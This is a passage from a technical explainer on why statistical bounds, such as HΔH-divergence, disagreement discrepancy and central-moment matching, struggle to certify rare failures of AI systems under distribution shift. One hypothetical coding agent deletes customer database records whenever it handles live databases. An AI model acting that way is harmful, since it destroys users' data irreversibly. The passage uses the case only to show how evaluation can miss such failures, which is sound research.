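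Proofs of this kind rely on situations that look the same in all the available data but require different answers. For example, suppose all test prompts have risk scores below 50 and are harmless, while all real requests score above 50. If the real requests are all dangerous, a threshold of 50 is perfect in both settings. If they are all harmless, a filter that blocks nothing is perfect in both. Either way λ is 0, and covariate shift holds because no score occurs in both settings. But the developer can't tell which case is true. Every real request a filter blocks is an error if the requests are harmless, and every one it lets through is an error if they are dangerous. The filter's error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong on at least half of the real requests.

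The HΔH-divergence can be small even when λ is large. Suppose the test prompts have only even scores and the real requests only odd ones, with every score equally likely. Any range of scores contains almost as many even numbers as odd ones, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most one in fifty, and half the HΔH-divergence is 0.02. All the test prompts are harmless, so the developer chooses a filter that blocks nothing. If all the real requests are dangerous, the filter makes no errors in the test but gets every real request wrong. Covariate shift again holds, since each score still has only one correct verdict. TV is 1, so a bound based on it would be vacuous. The HΔH-divergence is tiny because threshold filters can't separate odd scores from even ones, and almost all of the resulting bound comes from λ, which is about 1.

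The theorems are about learning, but these examples also matter for a finished system. A method for certifying the filter would receive the same data whether the real requests were harmless or dangerous, so it could not guarantee an error rate below 100%.

The theorems also affect reweighting, a popular remedy that weights each labelled source example by how common such inputs are in the target. Ben David, Lu and colleagues describe two tasks that no one can distinguish using the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

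More unlabelled data can help under stronger assumptions, but the amount needed can be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even if the source and target are closely related and a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of this data can be unlabelled, which suits a developer with plenty of traffic and few judgements, but the number of possible prompts is enormous.

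### Bounds computed on images

An impossibility theorem concerns the worst case, and actual tasks may be easier. Breitholtz and Johansson tested this by constructing two image tasks that favor the bounds. Both tasks satisfy covariate shift, and every kind of image in the target also occurs in the source.

The digit task combines MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with MNIST-M, which blends those digits with patches of photographs. The network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the source data, one-twelfth of the zeros come from MNIST-M, two-twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten-twelfths of the nines. The remaining images form the target. The medical task uses two collections of chest X-rays, with 246,072 images in the source and 89,696 in the target, and the network must recognise the X-rays with no finding of disease. In both tasks, the most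 over-represented images are about 11 times as common in the target as in the source.

The researchers left out the HΔH bound because nobody can carry out the maximisation over a class of neural networks. They chose four bounds they could compute, although one contains a term similar to λ that required the target labels. They put all four into *PAC-Bayes* form. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a network whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution, and includes a penalty for the distance between this distribution and a reference distribution. If the reference is the network's random starting point, training moves the weights far from it and the penalty is large.

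With such a reference, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks, although random guessing between two answers gives an average error of only 0.5. The researchers then trained each network briefly on part of the source data and centred the reference on the result. After further training on all the source data, they computed the bounds on the part they had not used for the reference. Some of the bounds then fell below 1. The tightest bound needs target labels. The second tightest was close to it and weights each source error by how many times more common the image is in the target than in the source. This bound needs no target labels when the weights are known, and the experiment treated them as known exactly.

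The penalty for moving away from the reference accounted for much of the looseness. One bound multiplies this penalty and part of the source error by the largest weight, 11, so even a penalty of 0.1 makes the bound vacuous. Another adds a distance between the two sets of images. This distance was large from the start, and training could not reduce it because it does not depend on the network. In the bound that uses target labels, the term resembling λ could be a significant part of the total once the penalty was small.

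The penalty in this experiment arises because training and certification use related data. A developer can avoid it by testing a finished system on prompts that played no part in its training, which gives a direct estimate of its evaluation error. The developer still has to deal with the distance and the unobservable term, usually without known weights. In addition, the PAC-Bayes guarantees are for networks with randomly drawn weights, whereas companies normally deploy one fixed set.

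### Letting a critic look for the worst plausible labels

Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), get usable bounds by dropping the maximum over all pairs of classifiers. The developer needs a bound for only one classifier, h, so Rosenfeld and Garg keep h fixed and look for a second classifier that disagrees with it in a particular way.

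For any other classifier h′, Rosenfeld and Garg define the *disagreement discrepancy* as the rate at which h and h′ disagree in deployment minus the rate at which they disagree in evaluation. If h′ always gave the correct label, every disagreement would be an error by h, and the discrepancy would be exactly R(Q) − R(P). The correct deployment labels are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic* to agree with h on evaluation inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs, which requires no deployment labels. The critic is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or final outputs as input.

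They then assume that the true labels have a disagreement discrepancy with h no larger than the critic's. In other words, the actual shift harms the classifier no more than the worst simple labelling that the search turned up. With n inputs from each distribution, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ measured R(P) + measured discrepancy of the critic + √[5 · ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

Suppose an image classifier errs on 5% of evaluation images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of evaluation images and 40% of deployment images, a discrepancy of 0.37. With 10,000 images of each kind and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.034, so the classifier's deployment error is at most about 45%. This bound may be informative for a photograph classifier under a large shift.

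The assumption is more plausible than the worst case behind the HΔH bound, because nobody chose the true labels to make h fail. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that a truly adversarial labelling would produce an accuracy of exactly 0%, which does not happen in practice. They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite and medical images, with several ways of training the classifiers. *Coverage* in the table is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted limit. The *average gap* is the mean difference between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

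| Method | Coverage, ordinary training | Average gap | Coverage, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic on internal features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on final outputs | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Critic on final outputs, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 | 13.3% | 8.5 |

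The last row shows an earlier method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence. Its estimates were closer on average after ordinary training, but it overestimated accuracy in most cases. The critic on final outputs rarely overestimated accuracy after ordinary training, and when it did, it was off by only about 0.1 points on average.

*Domain-adversarial training* adjusts a network's features until a classifier can't tell source inputs from target inputs. Most of the invalid bounds came from networks trained this way, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. A critic that agrees with h on the source and disagrees on the target also separates the two domains, so training that makes them inseparable in the features makes such a critic hard to find. The measured discrepancy then falls whether or not the actual errors do, so the method provides weaker evidence about systems trained to look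 the same on both distributions.

The critic's assumption may not hold for a new shift. Using deployment labels, Rosenfeld and Garg could establish with high probability that it held for more than half of their datasets. A developer has no such labels before release and must rely on the new case being similar to those researchers have checked. The size of the errors is also an obstacle for an assistant. An average gap of 14.9 points is about 1,500 times the assistant's evaluation error of 1 in 10,000. Reducing the sampling term alone to 0.0001 would require more than a billion inputs from each distribution.

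### Model updates and categories of tasks

More recent work applies similar bounds to decisions that companies make after release. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) examines how performance on the original inputs changes when a developer replaces a model with one trained on shifted data. In the paper's example, a hospital updates its imaging model with scans from another hospital's new machines and wants to be sure that the model still works for its existing patients. This is the reverse of predicting how a tested model will perform on new inputs. The bound adds up estimation errors, the change in the model's outputs, and a penalty for the shift in inputs.

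The penalty multiplies a distance between the input distributions by the model's maximum sensitivity, the fastest rate at which its loss can change as the input changes. Nobody can compute this maximum for a large network, so Anjidani and colleagues use a high percentile of the sensitivities they measure, such as the 99th. The guarantee holds only if this percentile is at least as large as the true maximum, but it leaves out the inputs where the loss changes fastest.

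Anjidani and colleagues tried a simplified score on 20 candidate updates to an image classifier. The score's rank correlation with the actual harm was 0.944, and at one cutoff for what counts as harmful, it perfectly separated the harmful updates from the others. A simple baseline, the model's confidence in its top answer, did nearly as well, with a correlation of -0.874 and a separation score of 0.98 out of 1. The experiments on images and synthetic data support using the score to rank updates, but the researchers acknowledge that the value of the bound may be conservative.

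For AI agents, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a margin of error for its comparison of task categories, or *cells*. The distance it estimates is TV between the categories, which is also half the H-divergence for the class of all classifiers that look only at a task's category. With k cells and n tasks from each distribution, the estimate is within

√(k/n) + √[2 · ln(2/β) / n]

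of the true distance between the categories, with probability at least 1 − β. In the earlier example with three topics and a TV of 0.05, samples of 10,000 would leave a margin of about 0.044 at 95% confidence, nearly as large as the distance itself. With 100 cells, the margin would be about 0.13.

The distance between categories bounds the change in expected reward only if the agent does equally well on every task within a cell. If its expected reward can differ by up to ζ between two tasks in the same cell, the paper adds ζ to the bound. The proof replaces each task's expected reward with the lowest expected reward in its cell. The difference between the two is at least 0 and at most ζ for every task, so a shift within the cells can change the average difference by at most ζ.

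Suppose bug fixes make up 40% of a coding agent's tasks in both evaluation and deployment, and the other categories match too, so the measured distance between category frequencies is 0. But 1 in 1,000 of the test bugs involves a live customer database, compared with 1 in 20 of the real ones, and the agent deletes records whenever it works on such a database. The overall failure rate from this cause is then fifty times higher in deployment (0.02) than in evaluation (0.0004), despite identical category frequencies.

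The term ζ covers this case, but it makes the bound vacuous. The agent always fails on some bug fixes and always succeeds on others, so ζ is 1. It would still be 1 if the agent were certain to fail on only one task in the cell, however rare that task was. A developer who knew about the danger could give database bugs their own cell. Otherwise, the developer can only divide the tasks more finely and hope to isolate the failures. Splitting each of 100 cells into 100 gives 10,000 cells, and with 10,000 tasks from each distribution, the margin of error on the distance is greater than 1.

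## Bounds from matching a finite number of moments

An analyst can describe each input by numerical features and compare the *moments* of the two distributions, which are the averages of those features and their powers. Estimating moments takes far less data than sorting inputs into fine categories. But to bound the deployment error, the analyst must show that a small difference in moments implies a small total variation distance, and that requires assumptions about the shape of both distributions.

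### The Central Moment Discrepancy

Let x be a feature with values between 0 and 1, such as the output of one unit in a neural network, and let μ be its mean. The j-th *raw moment* of x is the average of x^j. The j-th *central moment*, c_j, is the average of (x − μ)^j. The second central moment is the variance, and the third reflects how lopsided the distribution is.

The *Central Moment Discrepancy*, or CMD, comes from Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*. For one feature and the first K moments it is

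CMD_K(P, Q) = |μ_P − μ_Q| + |c₂(P) − c₂(Q)| + … + |c_K(P) − c_K(Q)|.

With several features, each term becomes the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of moments, one entry per feature.

Suppose the feature equals 0.4 for half of the test prompts and 0.6 for the other half. In deployment, it equals 0.2 for half of the prompts and 0.8 for the other half. In both settings, the mean is 0.5 and the third and fifth central moments are zero. The variance is 0.01 in the test and 0.09 in deployment, and the fourth central moment is 0.0001 in the test and 0.0081 in deployment. CMD_5 is therefore 0.08 + 0.008 = 0.088. TV is 1, because no value occurs in both settings.

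*Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (Zellinger, Moser and colleagues, 2017) explains why central moments are used. If a feature is always close to 0.95 in one setting and close to 0.85 in the other, the means differ by 0.1 but the fourth raw moments differ by about 0.29. A distance built on raw moments counts the same small shift again at every order, which can make training unstable, whereas one built on central moments counts it only once, in the mean.

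Practitioners mostly use the CMD during training. They add it to the classification loss, so that the network learns to classify the source data while giving its internal features similar moments on source and target. The CMD takes little compute. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, it needs one pass over the 20,000 inputs to find the means and another to find the central moments. The standard form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a popular alternative, compares every pair of inputs, which takes 300 million comparisons.

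Most applications stop at five moments. Zellinger and colleagues justify stopping early by showing that the largest possible contribution of each term shrinks as the order rises. For one feature, they bound this contribution at 0.55 for the second moment and 0.17 for the fifth. Leaving out the higher moments therefore has little effect on the distance, but this doesn't show that the effect on the error is also small.

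In their experiments, a network learned to predict whether a reviewer had given at least four stars, using reviews of one kind of product, such as books. It was then tested on reviews of another kind, such as kitchen appliances. Networks trained with the CMD outperformed those trained with three competing methods. The CMD can also be used just for measurement. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) uses a program called Sentence-BERT to turn each clinical text written by a language model into a list of numbers, then measures distribution shift using the CMD with five moments.

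### Why similar moments are not enough

Two distributions of a bounded feature are identical if all their moments agree. When the central moment discrepancy (CMD) is computed from only finitely many moments, it can be zero for different distributions. The commonly used version also treats each feature separately, so it does not measure how features vary together.

In 2017, Zellinger and colleagues showed that if the CMD shrinks to zero and a remainder from the unmatched moments is zero, the averages of every bounded continuous function converge. This covers the classifier's error if the loss varies continuously with the features, but not if the loss jumps from 0 to 1. The result also gives no upper bound on the error for any particular CMD value.

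Zellinger and colleagues state the problem in their later paper on generalization. For the worst labelling, the gap between evaluation and deployment error equals TV, so a moment-based guarantee must show that similar moments imply a small TV. They don't for distributions in general, so the task is to find a class of distributions for which they do and to calculate how small TV becomes.

### Maximum-entropy densities

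The features have probability density p in evaluation and q in deployment. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the uniform density equals 1 everywhere. *Differential entropy*, h(p) = −∫ p ln p, measures how evenly a density spreads its probability. It is 0 for the uniform density and negative for every other density on this space.

Many densities share the same first K moments. The *maximum-entropy density* p\* is the one among them with the highest entropy, which makes it the most even density compatible with those moments. For a single feature it has the form

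p\*(x) = exp(a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_K x^K).

If we fix only a mean of 0.5, p\* is uniform. If we fix the mean and the mean square, p\* can be a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The moments determine the coefficients, so two maximum-entropy densities with the same moments are identical.

Actual features will not follow p\* exactly. Zellinger and colleagues therefore introduce an *entropy gap* ε and require h(p\*) − h(p) to be at most ε, and likewise for q. This difference equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p\*, which measures the information lost by describing p only through its moments. Pinsker's inequality then limits the L1 distance between p and p\* to √(2ε).

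We can now bound the distance from p to q by going through p\* and q\*. The distances from p to p\* and from q\* to q are each at most √(2ε), so they add up to at most √(8ε). We have to bound the remaining distance, from p\* to q\*, using the similarity of the moments.

The middle step can be large even when the moments differ only slightly. Suppose the feature follows a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0001, centred on 0.5 in evaluation and on 0.501 in deployment. Both curves are maximum-entropy densities for two moments, so ε is 0. The means and the mean squares each differ by only about 0.001. But the centres are ten standard deviations apart, so the curves hardly overlap and TV is almost 1. Zellinger and colleagues use a similar example to show that they need further conditions.

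### Smooth high-entropy densities

Their theorem covers what they call smooth high-entropy densities. A density belongs to this class if it meets three conditions.

1. Its entropy is within ε of the maximum possible for its moments.
2. Its logarithm never goes above (3K − 6)/2 or below −(3K − 6)/2. The density therefore has no extreme peaks and no empty regions.
3. The density of each single feature changes gradually. Formally, the K-th derivative of its logarithm has a root mean square of at most 5^(K−4).

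The narrow bell curves fail the second condition because each peaks at about 4,000 times the uniform density and is almost zero elsewhere.

Theorem 1 measures moments with Legendre polynomials, which are fixed combinations of x, x² and higher powers. Let Δ be the sum of the absolute differences between their averages in evaluation and deployment, over all features and all orders up to K. If both densities meet the conditions and Δ is at most 1/[2C(K + 1)], then

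L1 distance between p and q ≤ √(2C) · Δ + √(8ε), where C = 2e^((3K−1)/2).

| Moments (K) | Density allowed, relative to uniform | Largest Δ allowed | Multiplier √(2C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | exactly 1 | 0.0068 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.22 to 4.5 | 0.0011 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 0.011 to 90 | 0.000038 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.000006 to 163,000 | 0.00000001 | 2,800 |

With two moments, the theorem covers only the uniform density, for which there is nothing to prove. Each further moment widens the range of densities covered and multiplies √(2C) by about 2.1. This widening causes the exponential growth. If the analyst instead keeps the limits on the density and its derivatives fixed while adding moments, the constant levels off at a value set by the density limit.

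Moment matching is a popular training technique, but Zellinger and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that guaranteed it would give a low error. They describe those guarantees as loose because they had to cover distributions of every shape. Theorem 1 specifies which shapes make a few moments informative, and how much each departure from those shapes weakens the guarantee. Zellinger (2020) explains in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation*, a doctoral thesis containing the same theorems, that moment matching is more likely to succeed when the matched moments carry more information about the two distributions, and that smoother distributions need fewer moments.

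### The bound with five features and five moments

Theorem 2 replaces the true moments with moments estimated from n inputs from each distribution. With d features, a class of classifiers with VC dimension v, and probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

R(Q) ≤ measured R(P) + √[4(v · ln(2en/v) + ln(4/δ)) / n] + λ + √(2eC) · Δ + √(8C) · √[dK/(nδ)] + √(8ε).

Here Δ is calculated from the samples. The first square root allows for error in measuring R(P), and the square root containing dK allows for error in measuring the moments. The theorem also requires that the sample size be above a set minimum and Δ below a set maximum.

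Zellinger and colleagues work through a case with five features, five moments, a one-layer network and 80% confidence. They limit the density to between 0.0067 and 148 times uniform, slightly different limits from those in the general definition, and calculate the constants for them directly. This reduces the number of inputs required from each distribution to 6.3 billion, from about 17 billion under the general formula. Δ must be at most 0.000023, and according to the paper, a CMD of at most 6.7 × 10⁻¹² is enough to ensure this.

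| Part of the bound | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Allowance for measuring the evaluation error | 0.0003 |
| Allowance for measuring the moments | 0.0144 |
| Moment discrepancy, at the largest value allowed | 0.002 |
| √(8ε) | depends on the densities |
| λ | unknown without deployment labels |

The first two rows add up to 0.0148 before rounding. Even if the measured error, the discrepancy, ε and λ were all zero, the bound on the failure rate could not be lower than about 1.5%. For the assistant that fails on 1 test prompt in 10,000, the bound would allow at least 14.9 million failures in a billion requests.

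The theorem adds the whole L1 distance to the evaluation error, although adding half would be enough. Correcting this would lower the floor to about 0.75%, which is still 75 times the assistant's measured rate. Reducing the published allowance for the moments to 0.0001 would take about 130 trillion inputs from each distribution. The allowance also grows with the number of features, and would be about 0.2 with 1,000 features and 6.3 billion inputs.

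The limit on Δ is harder to meet than the sample-size requirement. Even if evaluation and deployment were identical and every feature were uniform, chance differences between two samples of 6.3 billion inputs would typically make Δ about 15 times the permitted maximum. Δ would usually stay within the limit only with more than a trillion inputs from each distribution. The limit stated in terms of the CMD is stricter still. With 6.3 billion inputs per sample, the two sample means of a single feature would typically differ by about 4 millionths, which is about 600,000 times the limit.

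The theorem's probability statement applies to samples drawn after the features are fixed. If a developer trained the features until the moments of these particular samples agreed more closely, applying the theorem would require a fresh pair of samples, whose moments would again differ by chance.

λ appears in the bound even though the example assumes covariate shift, because the features can leave out part of the input, just as the recorded question left out the assistant's memory.

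### How small the entropy gap must be

Because of the square root, a gap of only ε = 0.01 adds 0.28 to the bound. For √(8ε) to fall to 0.0001, the assistant's measured failure rate, ε must be about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. To reach one in a million, ε must be about 1.25 × 10⁻¹³. Using half the L1 distance raises the last figure only to 5 × 10⁻¹³.

Dependence between features also increases ε. The theorem uses moments of single features, not of products of features, which keeps the number of moments manageable as features are added. The most even density with those moments has independent features, so any dependence in the real data lowers the entropy below the maximum. For one pair of features with a small correlation r, the entropy gap is at least about r²/2, which makes √(8ε) at least about 2r. A correlation of 0.1 thus adds at least 0.2 to the bound, and keeping the addition to 0.0001 requires every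 correlation to be below about 0.00005. Zellinger and colleagues note that many learning algorithms produce loosely coupled features, but certifying rare failures would require almost no coupling.

### Thinly populated regions

The second condition matters most for rare inputs. In the worked example, the density must be at least 0.0067 times the uniform density everywhere. A region that takes up a thousandth of the feature space must therefore receive at least 6.7 of every million inputs, in both evaluation and deployment.

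This excludes some of the shifts a developer most needs to know about. The assistant described earlier fails on the 5% of real requests written in a language missing from the tests. If one of the features identifies the language, the test density is zero where those requests fall, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. If no feature reflects the language, the densities may meet every condition, but the same features now go with different losses, and this danger enters the bound only through λ.

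Even where the condition holds, a thin region's probability can differ greatly between evaluation and deployment. The density limits allow a region to be about 22,000 times as common in deployment as in evaluation, so one that receives 1 in 10 million test inputs could receive 0.2% of real requests. The bound has to cover such differences through Δ and ε, and it covers them very loosely. Suppose p\* assigns a region a probability of one in a million, and the test inputs fall there half as often. That alone makes ε at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and √(8ε) at least 0.0011, which is more than a thousand times the region's probability.

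As stated, the second condition applies to all features jointly, so it gets stricter as the number of features grows. If 1,000 independent features had the same density, that density would have to stay within about 0.5% of uniform. But the proof uses the limit for only one feature at a time, so a weaker condition would be enough.

### Checking the conditions

Data can sometimes refute the density limits. Dividing each of the five features into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells. If the limits hold, a sample of 6.3 billion inputs should have an expected count of at least 420 in every cell, so an empty cell would be strong evidence against them. With 100 intervals per feature, there are ten billion cells and fewer than one input per cell on average, so an empty cell is almost no evidence against the limits. The third condition does not help, because it makes the density of each single feature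 smooth but does not prevent narrow gaps in combinations of features.

Confirming that ε is small is harder, because we must show that the entropy of the real density is not much lower than that of p\*. As in the coin-tossing example for TV, we can set the density in each of an astronomical number of tiny pieces to 1.9 or 0.1 at random. We could not distinguish the result from a uniform density with any feasible sample, and its moments would be practically the same. Yet ε would be about 0.49 and √(8ε) about 2, so the bound would be vacuous.

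The theorem also requires features with a density, so no single value can have positive probability. Text prompts are strings of characters, and a fixed program turns each string into one list of numbers. The features can therefore take only a countable set of values, so they have no density and the theorem does not apply as it stands. Adding random noise to the features would give them a density, but it would also make prompts with nearby features harder to tell apart, which could increase λ.

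*Moment Alignment* (2025) matches a different kind of quantity, the derivatives of the loss across several source domains. Its bound relies on the strong assumptions that the target is a mixture of those sources, that one predictor is optimal in all of them, and that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters of the final classifier, which means that it curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. A deployment with requests in an untested language violates the first assumption because it is not a mixture of the tested domains.

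Matching more moments would reduce ε, because the entropy of p\* approaches the entropy of p as K grows. But Zellinger and colleagues could not calculate how many moments a given accuracy requires, even for smooth densities, and called this an open problem. So a developer who has matched five moments has no rule for deciding whether five are enough.

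## What finite moments miss about rare inputs

Unless the analyst can restrict the shapes of the evaluation and deployment distributions, matching any finite number of moments can't show that the two are close. They can agree on every moment compared and still have no inputs in common. A rare kind of input can also appear in deployment but change the moments too little for any realistic sample to detect.

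### Equal moments without overlap

Suppose a feature of the test prompts is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In deployment, the feature takes only three values: 0 in 4/9 of requests, √0.6 (about 0.775) in 5/18, and −√0.6 in the remaining 5/18.

| Moment | Test prompts | Real requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, third and fifth | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1/3 | 2 × 5/18 × 0.6 = 1/3 |
| Fourth | 1/5 | 2 × 5/18 × 0.36 = 1/5 |
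| Sixth | 1/7, about 0.143 | 2 × 5/18 × 0.216 = 0.12 |

The odd moments are zero because both distributions are symmetric. The first five moments agree, so after rescaling the feature to run from 0 to 1, the Central Moment Discrepancy with five moments is exactly 0. But TV is 1, because in deployment the feature always takes one of three fixed values, and the uniform distribution gives those values a total probability of zero.

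This matters most for inputs that are rare in the test. Suppose the assistant fails exactly when the feature is within one millionth of 0. That range contains one in a million test prompts but 4/9 of real requests, so the failure rate rises from one in a million to 44%.

A much smaller shift can also raise the failure rate. If 99% of real requests follow the test distribution and 1% follow the three-point distribution, the five moments still agree exactly. TV is only 0.01, but the failure rate is 0.44%, about 4,400 times the rate in the test.

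The example doesn't depend on isolated values either. We can divide the range from −1 to 1 into seven intervals by cutting it at the cosines of π/7, 2π/7 and 3π/7 and at their negatives (about ±0.901, ±0.623 and ±0.223). If the test prompts are spread evenly over the first, third, fifth and seventh intervals, and the real requests evenly over the other three, the two distributions also share their first five moments, and neither density is ever more than twice the uniform one. An assistant that failed only on those other three intervals would pass every test and fail on every real request. Zellinger and colleagues impose density limits that exclude this case, because each distribution leaves part of the range empty.

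Matching more moments helps, but only slowly. The three values and their weights come from *Gaussian quadrature*, a method for calculating integrals from a few well-chosen points. For any n, it gives a distribution on n points whose first 2n − 1 moments match those of the uniform distribution, so TV is 1 however many moments the analyst matches. Each point carries less weight as n grows. With 51 points and 101 matched moments, the middle value accounts for about 3% of requests. An analyst would have to match about 31,000 moments to reduce that share to 0.01%, the assistant's measured failure rate.

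### How little a rare input moves the moments

Now suppose that deployment differs from the test only by a small addition. A fraction ε of real requests comes from a new distribution R, and the rest follow P:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

Each raw moment then changes by ε times the difference between its values under R and P. If the feature lies between 0 and 1, all its raw moments do too, so none can change by more than ε, whatever R is.

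Suppose ε is one in a million, or 1,000 requests in a billion, and the feature is uniform in the test. The mean shifts most when R lies entirely at one end of the range, and then by only 0.0000005. The feature's standard deviation is about 0.289, so the average over n requests has a standard error of 0.289/√n. This falls to the size of the shift when n is about 330 billion. Even then the evidence is weak, since chance alone produces a deviation of one standard error or more about a third of the time.

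Coming across an input from R takes far fewer requests. The probability that 3 million requests include none is (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 5%. The developer must still notice the input, perhaps because a grader flags the failure or a reviewer sees an unfamiliar kind of request. The developer can't notice it from an average over all the requests, because averaging discards the individual inputs.

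With more moments, an analyst who knew where R lay could combine them into the polynomial most sensitive to that value. The table shows how many real requests are needed with this polynomial before the shift equals one standard error, assuming the analyst knows the test moments exactly.

| Moments combined | R at one end of the range | R in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 330 billion | the mean does not change |
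| 2 | 125 billion | 800 billion |
| 5 | 29 billion | 400 billion |
| 100 | 98 million | 16 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.6 billion |

If the new inputs lie at the end of the feature's range, high powers pick them out well, because x¹⁰⁰ is close to zero unless x is close to 1. If they lie in the middle, the analyst would need more than 500,000 moments to reduce the number of requests required to 3 million. If the feature has the same distribution under R as under P, none of its moments change, and no amount of data on it will reveal the difference.

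### The tail and the centre

The advantage at the ends of the range reflects a general result. Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, revived an old bound on how far apart two distributions with the same moments can be, and gave a simple formula for it. Let F(x) and G(x) be the shares of inputs whose feature is at most x under the two distributions. If the first 2p moments agree, then

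|F(x) − G(x)| ≤ 1 / (vᵀM⁻¹v),

where v is the list 1, x, x², …, x^p and M is a square table of moments. Counting rows and columns from 0, the entry in row i and column j is the moment of order i + j.

If the two matched moments are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bound is 1/(1 + x²). At x = 0 the bound equals 1, so the two moments give no information about how much of the distribution lies below the mean. At x = 10, ten standard deviations from the mean, it is 1/101, or about 1%.

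This contrast grows as more moments match. If two distributions share the first 20 moments of a normal distribution, the bound at x = 10 is below one in ten trillion, but at x = 0 it is still 0.37. Zellinger and colleagues cite Lindsay and Basak's result to explain why similar moments alone cannot guarantee a low error.

At x = 0, the greatest possible difference from the normal distribution is half of Lindsay and Basak's bound. Whether any distribution reaches this maximum depends on how many even moments match. If the number is even, one does. With four matched moments, two of them even, that distribution puts probability 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of ±√3. Its share at or below 0 is 5/6, compared with 1/2 for the normal distribution, and the difference of 1/3 is half the bound of 2/3. Lindsay and Basak implied that some distribution always reaches the maximum. Portnoy published a partial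 correction in 2015, and Portnoy's *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions* gives the proofs.

If the number of matched even moments is odd, no distribution attains the maximum difference, though some come arbitrarily close. For example, with only the mean and variance matched, almost all the probability can be at 0, with a tiny remainder far enough away to supply all the variance. The difference from the normal distribution at 0 then approaches 1/2. Portnoy shows that the same construction works at higher orders. Matching the sixth moment as well as the first five does not lower the limit of 1/3, because a tiny probability at a very distant value can supply the required sixth moment.

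The correction changes little for a developer. A distribution that shares 60 moments with the normal distribution can still differ from it by 0.11 at the median. Reducing the largest possible difference at the median to 0.0001 would require matching roughly 79 million moments.

### Rare inputs and extreme values

Moments are most informative about the tails of a distribution, but rare inputs don't always lie there. An input is rare if it belongs to a set with very small probability, whereas a feature value is extreme if it lies many standard deviations from the mean. Questions about one particular pair of drugs may make up one request in a million and still have an ordinary length, vocabulary and tone. If those are the only features, these questions lie in the centre of the distribution.

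Some features have no tail. If a feature is uniformly distributed, no value is more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, so every rare input has an unremarkable value of that feature. Extreme values can also be harmless. For example, an assistant may handle an unusually long prompt of 50,000 words well.

Moments are more useful when the feature itself measures danger. Suppose the feature is the dose mentioned in a medication question, and the assistant gives dangerous advice about very large doses. The mean dose is 400 milligrams, with a standard deviation of 100. The developer wants to find a dose that at most one question in a billion will exceed.

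By *Chebyshev's inequality*, which requires only the mean and standard deviation, at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. To get 1/k² down to one in a billion, k must be about 31,600, which corresponds to a dose of about 3.2 kilograms. Knowing that doses followed a normal distribution would reduce k to about six, which corresponds to a dose of about 1,000 milligrams.

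Part of the weakness might come from the inequality. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, show how to find the best bound the moments allow. They look for a polynomial that is at least 1 on the dangerous values and at least 0 everywhere else. Its average is at least the probability of a dangerous value, and the analyst can calculate it from the moments. The polynomial with the lowest average gives the tightest bound.

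Given only the first two moments, the tightest upper bound on the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is 1/(1 + k²). When k is large, this is only slightly tighter than Chebyshev's bound, and Bertsimas and Popescu show that some distributions reach the tighter bound. One puts probability 1/(1 + k²) at k standard deviations above the mean and the rest at 1/k standard deviations below it. With k = 10 and the same mean and standard deviation as before, about 1% of questions would mention a dose of 1,400 milligrams.

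The method also shows that the three-point distribution puts as much probability on 0 as its second and fourth moments allow. The polynomial (1 − 5x²/3)² equals 1 at x = 0 and is never negative. When the second and fourth moments are 1/3 and 1/5, its average is 1 − 10/9 + 5/9 = 4/9. No distribution with those moments can therefore put more than 4/9 of its probability on 0, and the three-point distribution puts exactly 4/9 there.

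For a single feature, a computer can find the tightest bound efficiently given any number of moments. For many features, Bertsimas and Popescu prove that finding it is NP-hard in general once third or higher moments are included, so no known method is fast in every case.

Higher moments strengthen tail guarantees if the developer knows them. For a feature with the moments of a normal distribution, applying the same reasoning to its fourth power reduces the required distance from 31,600 standard deviations to 234. Using the 42nd power reduces it to about 6.5, close to the true figure of about six.

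But a developer has to estimate these moments from data, and estimating a moment that would rule out extreme inputs requires a sample large enough to contain them. For a normal distribution, the 42nd moment depends mostly on values around 6.5 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one input in ten billion lies that far out. The standard error of the estimate stays larger than the moment until the sample reaches about 3 trillion inputs. With smaller samples, the estimate is usually much too low because the inputs that determine the moment are missing.

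### A distance that separates any two distributions

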